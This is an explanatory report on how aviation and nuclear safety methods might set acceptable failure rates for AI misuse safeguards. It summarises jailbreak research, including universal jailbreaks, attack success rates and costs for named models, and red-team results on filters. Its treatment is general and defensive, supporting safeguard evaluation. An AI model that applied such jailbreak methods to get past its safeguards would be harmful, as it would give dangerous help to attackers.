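# Acceptable failure rates for AI misuse safeguards: what aviation and nuclear safety engineering can and cannot lend

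## Failure rates, consequences and safeguards against misuse

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users of an artificial-intelligence model from getting harmful help from it, such as help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. They do not always work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems and found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A developer who offers such a model to the public therefore has to decide how much failure to accept.

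Decades ago, aviation and nuclear power also had to decide how much risk of failure to accept in their equipment. Aircraft designers work to figures such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and some nuclear regulators require operators to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Some AI researchers want to set limits for safeguards in a similar way, but others think the method does not transfer to AI. Their argument uses terms from safety engineering and computer security.

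### Probability and consequence

In engineering, risk has two parts, the probability of an event and its consequence, or how bad the event would be. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describes how assessors estimate both. It is an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, and it gives the writer's own views. Assessors first choose a time period, usually one year. They often round each probability to within a power of ten, because a plant may have hundreds or thousands of risks to compare. They measure breakdowns and shutdowns in money, and sort injuries into classes such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death. A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and consequence along the other.

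The matrix below uses invented figures and counts only financial losses, which are easy to multiply. Each cell shows the expected yearly loss, which is the cost of the event times its chance of happening in a year.

| Chance in a year | Event costing $10,000 | Event costing $1 million | Event costing $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
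| 1 in 100,000 | $0.10 | $10 | $1,000 |

On a risk matrix, a pump seal that bursts about once a decade and costs $10,000 sits in the top left corner, and a $100 million explosion with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any given year sits in the bottom right. Both have an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so they rank equally, even though a company can replace a seal every ten years indefinitely and may not survive the explosion. When a scenario could kill tens or thousands of people, assessors typically run much longer studies, call for several redundant layers of protection, and plot the result on an extended matrix.

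Decision-makers in mature industries see estimates of both inherent and residual risk for each hazard. Inherent risk is the risk if nobody does anything about the hazard. Residual risk is what remains once all protective measures are in place, and it is the risk the organisation carries. The MIRI essay reports no known case of a major AI laboratory publishing a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

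### The layers of protection and how each one fails

Developers use several safeguards together. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a set that they expect leading companies to use for an assistant that customers use online. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) A safeguard fails when what it is meant to prevent happens anyway, so each has its own kind of failure.

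| Layer | What it does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests | The model gives the help |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs, called classifiers, read the request and the answer and block harmful ones | A harmful exchange passes |
| Identity checks | Make it hard to open new accounts after a ban | An expelled user comes back under another name |
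| Account bans | Suspend and then expel users who keep making suspicious requests | The user gets what they need before the ban |
| Patching | Adds newly discovered weaknesses to the training data of the model and the filters, every 24 hours in this example | A known weakness still works, or nobody learns of it |

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), refusal training is the first line of defence against misuse but does not yet prevent all of it, and separate filters are now standard on the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses access controls and offline monitoring in addition to training and filters.

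A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again with every question. AISI has found them in every system it tested. Groups define "universal" differently, so a model can have a universal jailbreak by one definition and none by another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires consistent success on a majority of target questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as unrestricted access would give.

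To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers engage a red team: people or programs whose job is to defeat the safeguards.

Safeguards also fail when they block legitimate requests, such as a network administrator's question about a firewall. These failures are called false refusals. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models so as to miss fewer harmful requests. With the same filter, a developer can usually reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in the normal course of work, from hidden failures, which they do not. A false refusal is evident at least to the customer, who can complain, but a harmful answer that no filter flags is hidden, because the person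 who obtained it has good reason to keep quiet.

Jailbreaks also vary in seriousness. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on the model Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so a successful attacker may still get poor answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks in cyberattacks that works much like a risk matrix. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, raters score severity (chiefly how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use), then add the scores. Adding has roughly the same effect as the multiplication in the matrix above if each level is several times worse than the one below, which is what Anthropic intends for its own draft scale, built on similar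 scores. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on version 1.0 for now.

### A failure rate needs a unit

Nobody can interpret a failure rate of 1% without knowing what it is 1% of. The MIRI essay gives two limits from other fields. Very roughly, the oil and gas industry accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source, while NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance per mission of killing the crew. Comparing the two requires knowing how many missions NASA flies in a year, and even then, losing a crew is worse than one death.

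For language models there is no settled unit. Several are in use or on offer:

- The share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety startup, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.
- Weaknesses found per thousand red-team queries, which is how Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare designs of the company's filters.
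- Hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The subject matters too: he gives 5 hours for biological misuse against 10 minutes for other harmful content.
- Money. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own toolkit at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across every domain tested. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the price of finding one, if one exists, above $14,000.
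- The probability per year of a stated disaster. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, offer as an illustration a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The share of ordinary traffic that the safeguards refuse, which stands in for false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their newest filters, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. At a billion requests a day, 0.05% is still 500,000 refusals.

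The choice of unit can change which safeguard looks better. Cunningham and colleagues had red teams attack two filter designs and counted as a high-risk vulnerability any attack that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teams found 2 such vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the first design and 5 in 569,000 against its cheaper successor, or about 0.009 per thousand queries for each. The successor did worse on the average time to find a vulnerability, which was 33 hours. It did better against attacks that could answer all eight questions, since the red teams found one for the first design, after 100 hours of work, and none for the successor. However, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the successor, with substantial effort and automated tools. The counts are also very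 small, and the red teams' questions and rewards changed between the two tests.

Of these units, only the yearly probability of a disaster measures risk as engineers define it, because it includes a consequence. The others describe only the safeguard. Converting hours or attempts into expected deaths also requires estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much a successful jailbreak would help them. Clymer and colleagues build a quantitative model for this conversion.

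### What repetition does to a small probability

A per-attempt rate also hides the effect of scale. Let p be the probability that a safeguard fails on one attempt. The probability that it holds is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the probability that it holds on all n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one failure is whatever is left:

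1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard fails on average once in a million attempts and people make a million attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance is below 100% because, although the expected number of failures is one, some runs of a million attempts contain two or three failures and others contain none. With 100,000 attempts the chance is about 9.5%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. Limiting the chance of any failure in a million attempts to 1% would require a safeguard that fails about once in a hundred million.

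Gray Swan's rates are much higher than one in a million, so it takes far fewer attempts to raise the risk substantially. If attempts were independent, fifteen of them would raise the chance of at least one safeguard failure from 1.4% to about 19%, or from 5.7% to about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how fast the risk grows with repetition. In Gray Swan's own tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse did weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

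Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of the formula, in which every query has its own probability of drawing out the harmful behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

They call the result the aggregate risk. They worry that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release models that process billions a day. Most of these queries are harmless, so for misuse n should count only the harmful attempts, which the developer has to estimate. The general version also shows that "one in a million" is ambiguous. It may mean that every query has the same tiny chance of working, or that one query in a million works nearly every time. Over the first million queries, both cases give the same 63% chance of at least one success. After that the risks differ, because in the second case whoever finds the query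 that works can use it again and share it.

The probability of at least one failure is the right quantity to calculate when a single failure is enough to cause the harm, but often it takes more than one. Clymer and colleagues assume an attacker who works for more than two weeks and needs many answers, and they concede that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

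### Accidents and attacks

Engineers use the word safety for protection against accidents and security for protection against people who mean harm. Reliability engineering, the source of the matrix and most of the vocabulary above, deals with equipment failures such as corrosion, wear and stuck valves. These failures do not change in response to inspections, and past failures are some guide to future ones. Jailbreaks are deliberate, and an attacker can look for the one input in a million that works, learn from each refusal, and choose whichever model is easiest to break. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Misuse safeguards therefore belong to security, while the methods that aviation and nuclear power use to set acceptable failure rates come mostly from safety.

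### Three positions on acceptable failure

Some researchers, such as Clymer and colleagues, would have a developer release a model only if the expected harm stays below a set threshold, assuming safeguards work as well as tests suggest. A stricter view is that the developer must guarantee safety or withhold the capability. The MIRI essay describes mature industries this way, with companies starting an operation only if they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. Sceptics of both views would not rely on numerical targets at all, because a figure that nobody can verify may only reassure people. Buhl and colleagues report that critics make a similar complaint about safety cases.

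## How aviation sets acceptable failure probabilities

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits for equipment failures since the 1960s. The main American rule, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), applies to the systems of large passenger and cargo airplanes, such as the flight controls, hydraulics and electrics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rule and describes one acceptable way to comply in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), but manufacturers may propose others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a closely matching rule in CS-25, its certification specifications for large aeroplanes.

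Until 2024 the American rule had two tiers. Under the 2019 text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". A lesser failure that made it harder for the airplane or crew to cope had to be "improbable". The FAA rewrote the rule in August 2024. Its notice of the change, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), explains that some accidents had happened partly because the old standards did too little about failures that go unnoticed when they occur. Aircraft systems had also become much more integrated since the FAA set the old criteria in 1970. The new text stays close to EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* (January 2020).

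### Severity classes and their limits

Engineers who apply the rule start with "failure conditions", which are effects on the airplane, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, regardless of which parts caused them. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and accepts lower probabilities for more severe effects.

| Class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on people | Limit per flight hour | FAA's term for the limit |
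|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress and possibly injuries, significantly more work for the pilots | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | Remote |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots, or pilots too overloaded to be reliable | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | Extremely remote |
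| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the airplane | Two or more deaths | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Extremely improbable |

From minor upwards, each class has a limit a hundred times stricter than the one before, so classifying a failure condition one class too low makes its limit a hundred times too loose. The limits are approximate. Data on component failure rates are rarely precise, and the FAA accepts results within a factor of two of the limit for major conditions and a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

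The scale classes a failure that could kill two people and one that could kill four hundred as catastrophic, and sets the same probability limit for both. A risk matrix that ranks hazards by expected loss would rank the second higher if the two were equally likely. During the 2024 revision, Canada's regulator proposed counting any death as catastrophic. The FAA rejected the proposal because it departed from long-standing practice and the European definition.

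Engineers measure how likely a failure condition is by its average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times they expect the failure to occur over the whole life of every airplane of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes are expected to fly. In practice, they usually calculate the probability for one typical flight and divide by its length in hours. If a failure matters only during one phase, such as landing, they apply the limit per flight rather than per hour, because averaging over the hours spent cruising would understate the risk.

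A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so the catastrophic limit means little for one airplane. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time. This fits the FAA's verbal description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the life of all airplanes of the type.

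### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's history of the subject, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to the design of aircraft systems, or about one per ten million flight hours. They made that rate the limit for all of Concorde's catastrophic failure conditions combined, and set no limit for individual conditions.

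This proved awkward to apply. To show that an airplane met the total, somebody had to analyse every hazard in every system and add up the results, which the FAA describes as "onerous and somewhat impractical". When the British regulators carried the Concorde requirements over into their general airworthiness code, they assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

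10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 10% caused by systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

EASA gives the same three numbers and says regulators assumed the last one "arbitrarily". The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, uses the same word. EASA explains the first step by saying it seemed reasonable that system failures should not cause serious accidents more often in new airplanes than they had in the past.

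The result is a risk budget, meaning a limit on the total probability of a harm, which regulators divide among the parts of a system. Two of its inputs are rough historical estimates and the third is a convention. An airplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test but have three times the allowed total probability. However, many conditions may be far below their limits, which would reduce the total. The British regulators did not consider the value of a life or the cost of further improvement when they derived the budget. They required new designs to do no worse than the accident record of the day.

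Over 90 million flight hours, the imagined fleet of 1,000 airplanes would be permitted nine accidents under a total budget of one per ten million hours. No regulator would be content with that, and the FAA states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. The agency has kept the numbers since Concorde because experience in service shows that the whole method, including the parts without numbers, gives acceptable results. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to extend the one-in-a-billion figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

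Accidents are much rarer than they were in the 1960s. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident in nearly 12 million hours. This is only loosely comparable with the British estimate of one severe accident per million hours, because a severe accident need not kill anyone. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from limits on system failures, since the modern figure covers all causes. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* identifies pilots' performance and errors as significant factors in most accidents to large airplanes.

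### From a list of functions to a finding of compliance

A manufacturer first defines each system and lists its functions. Its engineers then carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function stopped working or worked wrongly, and assign each outcome a severity class. They do this before deciding how to build the system, because the classes determine how much redundancy and analysis it will need.

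One system can produce failure conditions of very different severity. For example, thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the airplane after landing. If they fail to deploy on the runway, the airplane takes longer to stop, but if one deploys in flight, the pilots may lose control. EASA therefore requires a manufacturer to show either that the airplane can fly on and land safely after an in-flight reversal, or that such a reversal meets the limits for its severity class.

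The engineers next divide the allowed probability among the failures that would have to combine. In a simplified case, a reverser deploys in flight only if a false command reaches it and a lock that should hold it shut has already failed unnoticed. Hidden failures such as the broken lock are called latent in aviation. If false commands occur once in a million hours, the lock may be broken at most one-thousandth of the time:

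10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

The manufacturer can control the second number by inspecting the lock. A lock that fails once in 100,000 hours needs a check every 100 hours, because the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed one in a thousand. If false commands were ten times as common, the airline would have to check the lock every 10 hours. Since 2024, the manufacturer has had to include any inspections its safety assessment relies on in the airplane's mandatory maintenance limits. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to inspections where practical.

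The product of the two numbers can still look fine when one of them is bad. A lock that was broken half the time would satisfy the calculation if false commands were rare enough, yet for half its life the airplane would be one failure away from disaster. The revised rule closes this gap for catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things about them:

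- Further redundancy is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of the other is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.
- The probability that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Meeting both numerical caps is not enough, because they multiply to one in a hundred million, ten times the catastrophic limit. At least one of the failures has to be rarer than its cap.

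The evidence a manufacturer must supply depends on the class of failure condition. For a minor condition, engineers usually only need to review the design and installation and confirm that the failure cannot spread to other functions. For a major one, a good service record on similar equipment may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis. Engineers work upwards from each component to find the effects of its failure, and downwards from each condition using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also record the sources of their failure rates and justify their assumptions. If a system is too new for good data, they add a margin to the design or the analysis. They may relax this margin once airlines have gained experience with the system, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks.

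Even when a manufacturer calculates the probability of a catastrophic condition at below one in a billion, the FAA generally considers the calculation insufficient on its own, because the assumptions and data behind it are uncertain. If experience indicates that the failure can happen, the manufacturer has not complied, regardless of the calculation. When the FAA first issued its probability figures in 1982, it said they were meant to supplement engineering judgement for systems that had become too complex to judge by inspection.

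The FAA exempts certain failures of evacuation equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, from its probability limits. Evacuations happen in so many different ways that the agency could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could calculate the chance that this equipment would fail when people needed it. It instead requires specified design features or reliability demonstrations. The FAA also leaves deliberate attacks out of the calculation. Its definition of an external event includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, and the industry has separate standards for protecting aircraft systems against those acts.

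### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to the one-in-a-billion limit, the FAA and EASA require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight and show that the airplane would survive. This applies even if the manufacturer can prove that a critical part fails only once in a trillion hours.

Early aviation regulators started with this requirement, asking whether an airplane could survive any single fault. They added probabilities later, when airplanes acquired many more systems whose failure could be fatal. British regulators kept the same priority for Concorde and set no numerical limit for any individual catastrophic condition, partly because they did not want anyone to use a low probability to excuse a single point of failure.

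The older rule is worth keeping even when probabilities are available. Suppose a crash requires two independent parts to fail during the same one-hour flight, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both is one in ten billion, and airlines can check each part's failure rate against their own records. With a single part that failed once in a billion hours, the calculated risk would be only ten times higher, but no test programme could confirm that rate. An error in the estimate would also matter more with a single part. If one of the two parts actually failed a hundred times as often as the engineers thought, the other would still have to fail to cause a crash.

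The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a backup that only appears redundant. The loss of two pumps that share a power supply, for example, may count as a single failure. To find shared causes of failure, engineers examine equipment installed close together, outside events such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, and mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every channel at once.

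The rule has narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur. The FAA forbids probabilistic methods for this judgement, presumably because they would again allow manufacturers to argue that a failure is acceptable because it is improbable. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is dangerous only in combination with weather or other conditions that are extremely remote. Separate rules cover certain jams of the flight controls.

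Manufacturers and regulators have disagreed about how far to apply the principle. In 2022 the FAA drafted a related rule on how system failures affect the loads on an airplane's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted the rule to exclude single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with the FAA that it should include them. The FAA kept them in, partly because it had long held that a single failure cannot count as extremely improbable, and partly because it judged that excluding them would reduce safety. EASA's version of the rule still differs in that it does not explicitly mention single failures.

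### Software receives a level of rigour

Engineers can estimate how often valves or bearings wear out by watching many of them. Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable random rate of breakdown. A mistake in a program is present in every copy and causes trouble whenever the triggering inputs arrive, though engineers can ask how often those inputs will arrive. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, which is a mistake in the requirements, design or construction. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA's probability figures apply only to causes that engineers can control statistically.

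Engineers can find errors in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively, but they cannot do this for complex or highly integrated systems, whose possible states are either impossible to list in full or too many to test. For these systems, regulators accept development assurance, a planned and documented process meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. The process must be more demanding when a malfunction would have worse consequences. EASA also lets a manufacturer take credit for the system's architecture, for example where functions or components have been developed independently of each other.

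The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American standards organisation. Its five levels follow the severity classes, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition to Level E for software with no safety effect. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B 69, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none. The objectives include reviewing requirements, tracing code to them, and measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At Level C the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

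A developer who meets all 71 objectives can report that the software is Level A, but has no grounds to claim that it fails once in a billion hours. The level reflects how carefully the software was developed. This gives people reason to trust the software, and regulators have decided it is the best evidence they can reasonably demand.

This matters for misuse safeguards because refusal training and filters are entirely software. An attack success rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often triggering inputs occur than to a valve's failure rate. Language models add some randomness, since the same request can get different answers, but the rate still depends on the inputs.

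Aviation's approach to software would also be difficult to copy. DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and then write code to satisfy them, so a reviewer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it satisfies. Developers train a language model on examples, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. They can review the training data, document the process and test the result, but they cannot do the line-by-line tracing that provides much of the confidence in Level A software. A developer who set a one-in-a-million limit for a safeguard would therefore be using aviation's method for hardware without yet having an equivalent of its method for software.

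### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much the calculation depends on the judgements made before it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because the single sensor it relied on gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had added MCAS to make the airplane handle more like earlier 737s when its nose was high.

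Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which set the limit at 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the ban would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

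The class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and correct it with the controls they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested this response in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test only moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls. On the real flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the crews had to work out what was happening amid all of them. The mistake was in the specification, which the software followed correctly, so more careful coding would not have helped.

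Aviation's method allows this kind of mistake because engineers do not calculate the probability of pilot error, which the FAA does not consider feasible. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis assumes that the response succeeds, in effect giving it a probability of one. EASA acknowledges that authorities have in the past accepted designs known to make errors more likely because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often inappropriate.

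After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. As the Act instructed, the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. Manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise each warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and should work out what happens if pilots do not. In complex situations, manufacturers may need to confirm specialists' judgement in a simulator or in flight. The FAA still does not ask manufacturers to quantify pilot error.

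## How nuclear regulators weigh risk against cost

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of technology. Risk analysts still summarize his question as "How safe is safe enough?" Starr assumed that a society's past choices reveal what it finds acceptable. He estimated that, for roughly the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from activities imposed on them, such as power generation.

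Past choices may be a poor guide, because people often put up with risks they dislike. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked members of an American civic group to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally judged the existing risks too high.

British aviation regulators based their risk budget for Concorde on real crashes, but power reactors had had too few serious accidents for nuclear regulators to do the same. American regulators instead imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required plants to be able to cope with them. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody calculated how much risk regulators were still accepting. No method for doing so existed until the agency published its Reactor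 Safety Study in October 1975.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study (report number WASH-1400), which examined two American reactors. His team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), estimates the probability and consequences of accidents by modelling the chains of events that lead to them. Some researchers now want to adapt it to AI.

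### One accident sequence in numbers

Analysts start an event tree with something going wrong, then split it at each safety measure into one branch for success and one for failure. All the figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. The reactor shuts down automatically, but the fuel still produces enough heat to melt itself, so pumps must keep cooling it. Two diesel generators can power the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can take over for about eight hours, until its control batteries run out. If that pump fails too, the operators have about an hour to restore power.

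A fault tree, like those that aircraft engineers draw, gives the probability for a branch such as "neither diesel works". If each diesel fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). However, dirty fuel or a maintenance mistake could disable both together. If such a common-cause failure happens 0.1% of the time, the probability that neither works rises to about 0.14%. Analysts often estimate the common-cause rate with a "beta factor", the share of failures that affect every unit.

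The plant then loses all its normal and emergency power 0.05 × 0.0014 = 0.00007 times a year, or about once in 14,000 years. The tree splits from there into four paths:

| Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (90%) | Yes (95%) | Core safe | 0.00005985 |
| Works (90%) | No (5%) | Core damage | 0.00000315 |
| Fails (10%) | Yes (50%) | Core safe | 0.0000035 |
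| Fails (10%) | No (50%) | Core damage | 0.0000035 |

The two damaging paths add up to 0.00000665 a year, or about once in 150,000 reactor-years. An analyst who forgot that the diesels could fail together would estimate about once in 530,000 reactor-years.

A full study adds up many sequences, including those that start with pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes. A Level 1 study stops at core damage. Level 2 also estimates how much radioactive material escapes the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Level 3 then estimates how many people that material would harm, given the weather, the local population and the evacuation plan. Each level adds assumptions to those of the level before it.

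### The American safety goals

Several people proposed a target long before regulators agreed on one. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, suggested limiting the chance of an accident about as bad as a mid-sized jet airliner crash to one in a million per reactor-year. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. The agency adopted its safety goals in August 1986, after years of workshops and a two-year trial.

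The goals state in words that people near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The NRC measures progress towards them with two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. In guidance for new types of reactor, this becomes 1 in 2 million per year.
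- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The corresponding figure is 1 in 500,000 per year.

Many industry commenters had asked for 1%. The NRC chose 0.1% because it judged this low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern about the plant, though it added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Both objectives are for the risk to an individual, so the figures are the same for a plant beside a city and one in the desert.

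Checking a plant against these objectives takes a Level 3 study. For everyday decisions, the NRC uses two measures that are easier to calculate. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. A large early release means that radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Together, the two limits allow the containment to fail early in one core-damage accident out of ten. Using the second limit in place of the 1 in 2 million objective also assumes that an average person living within a mile would die in no more than one in twenty of these releases.

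The NRC also proposed a limit of one in a million for any "large release", and its staff tried for several years to find a useful definition of the term. They found that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the NRC let them stop in 1993.

None of these figures is a licensing requirement. The NRC notes that the policy statement was not a regulation, although it influenced the agency's decisions about improvements at existing plants. In 1990 the commissioners said that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They had left sabotage out of the 1983 version because they had no basis for measuring its risk. For security, regulators instead specify a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist.

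### Approving small increases in risk

The NRC uses the two working figures when an operator wants to change a condition of its licence, such as how long the plant may run while a safety system is under repair. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 sorts proposals by how much they would increase the calculated risk per reactor-year.

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early release | NRC's response |
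|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for release |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider the change |

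The operator of a plant with a core-damage frequency of 4 in 100,000 might ask for two weeks instead of three days to repair a diesel generator. If a PRA shows that the change would add 2 in a million to that frequency, the request falls in the middle row, and the NRC can consider it because the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. If the total were 2 in 10,000, the agency would expect the operator to look for ways to reduce the risk.

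The operator must meet the criteria in both columns, keep adequate safety margins and track the cumulative effect of its changes, since many small increases could add up to a large one. It also can't offset a greater risk from common events with a smaller one from rare events such as earthquakes, even if the total stays the same. The NRC drew the boundaries between the rows as blurred bands because a PRA is too approximate to show for certain which side of a sharp line a plant is on.

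### Three regions of risk in Britain

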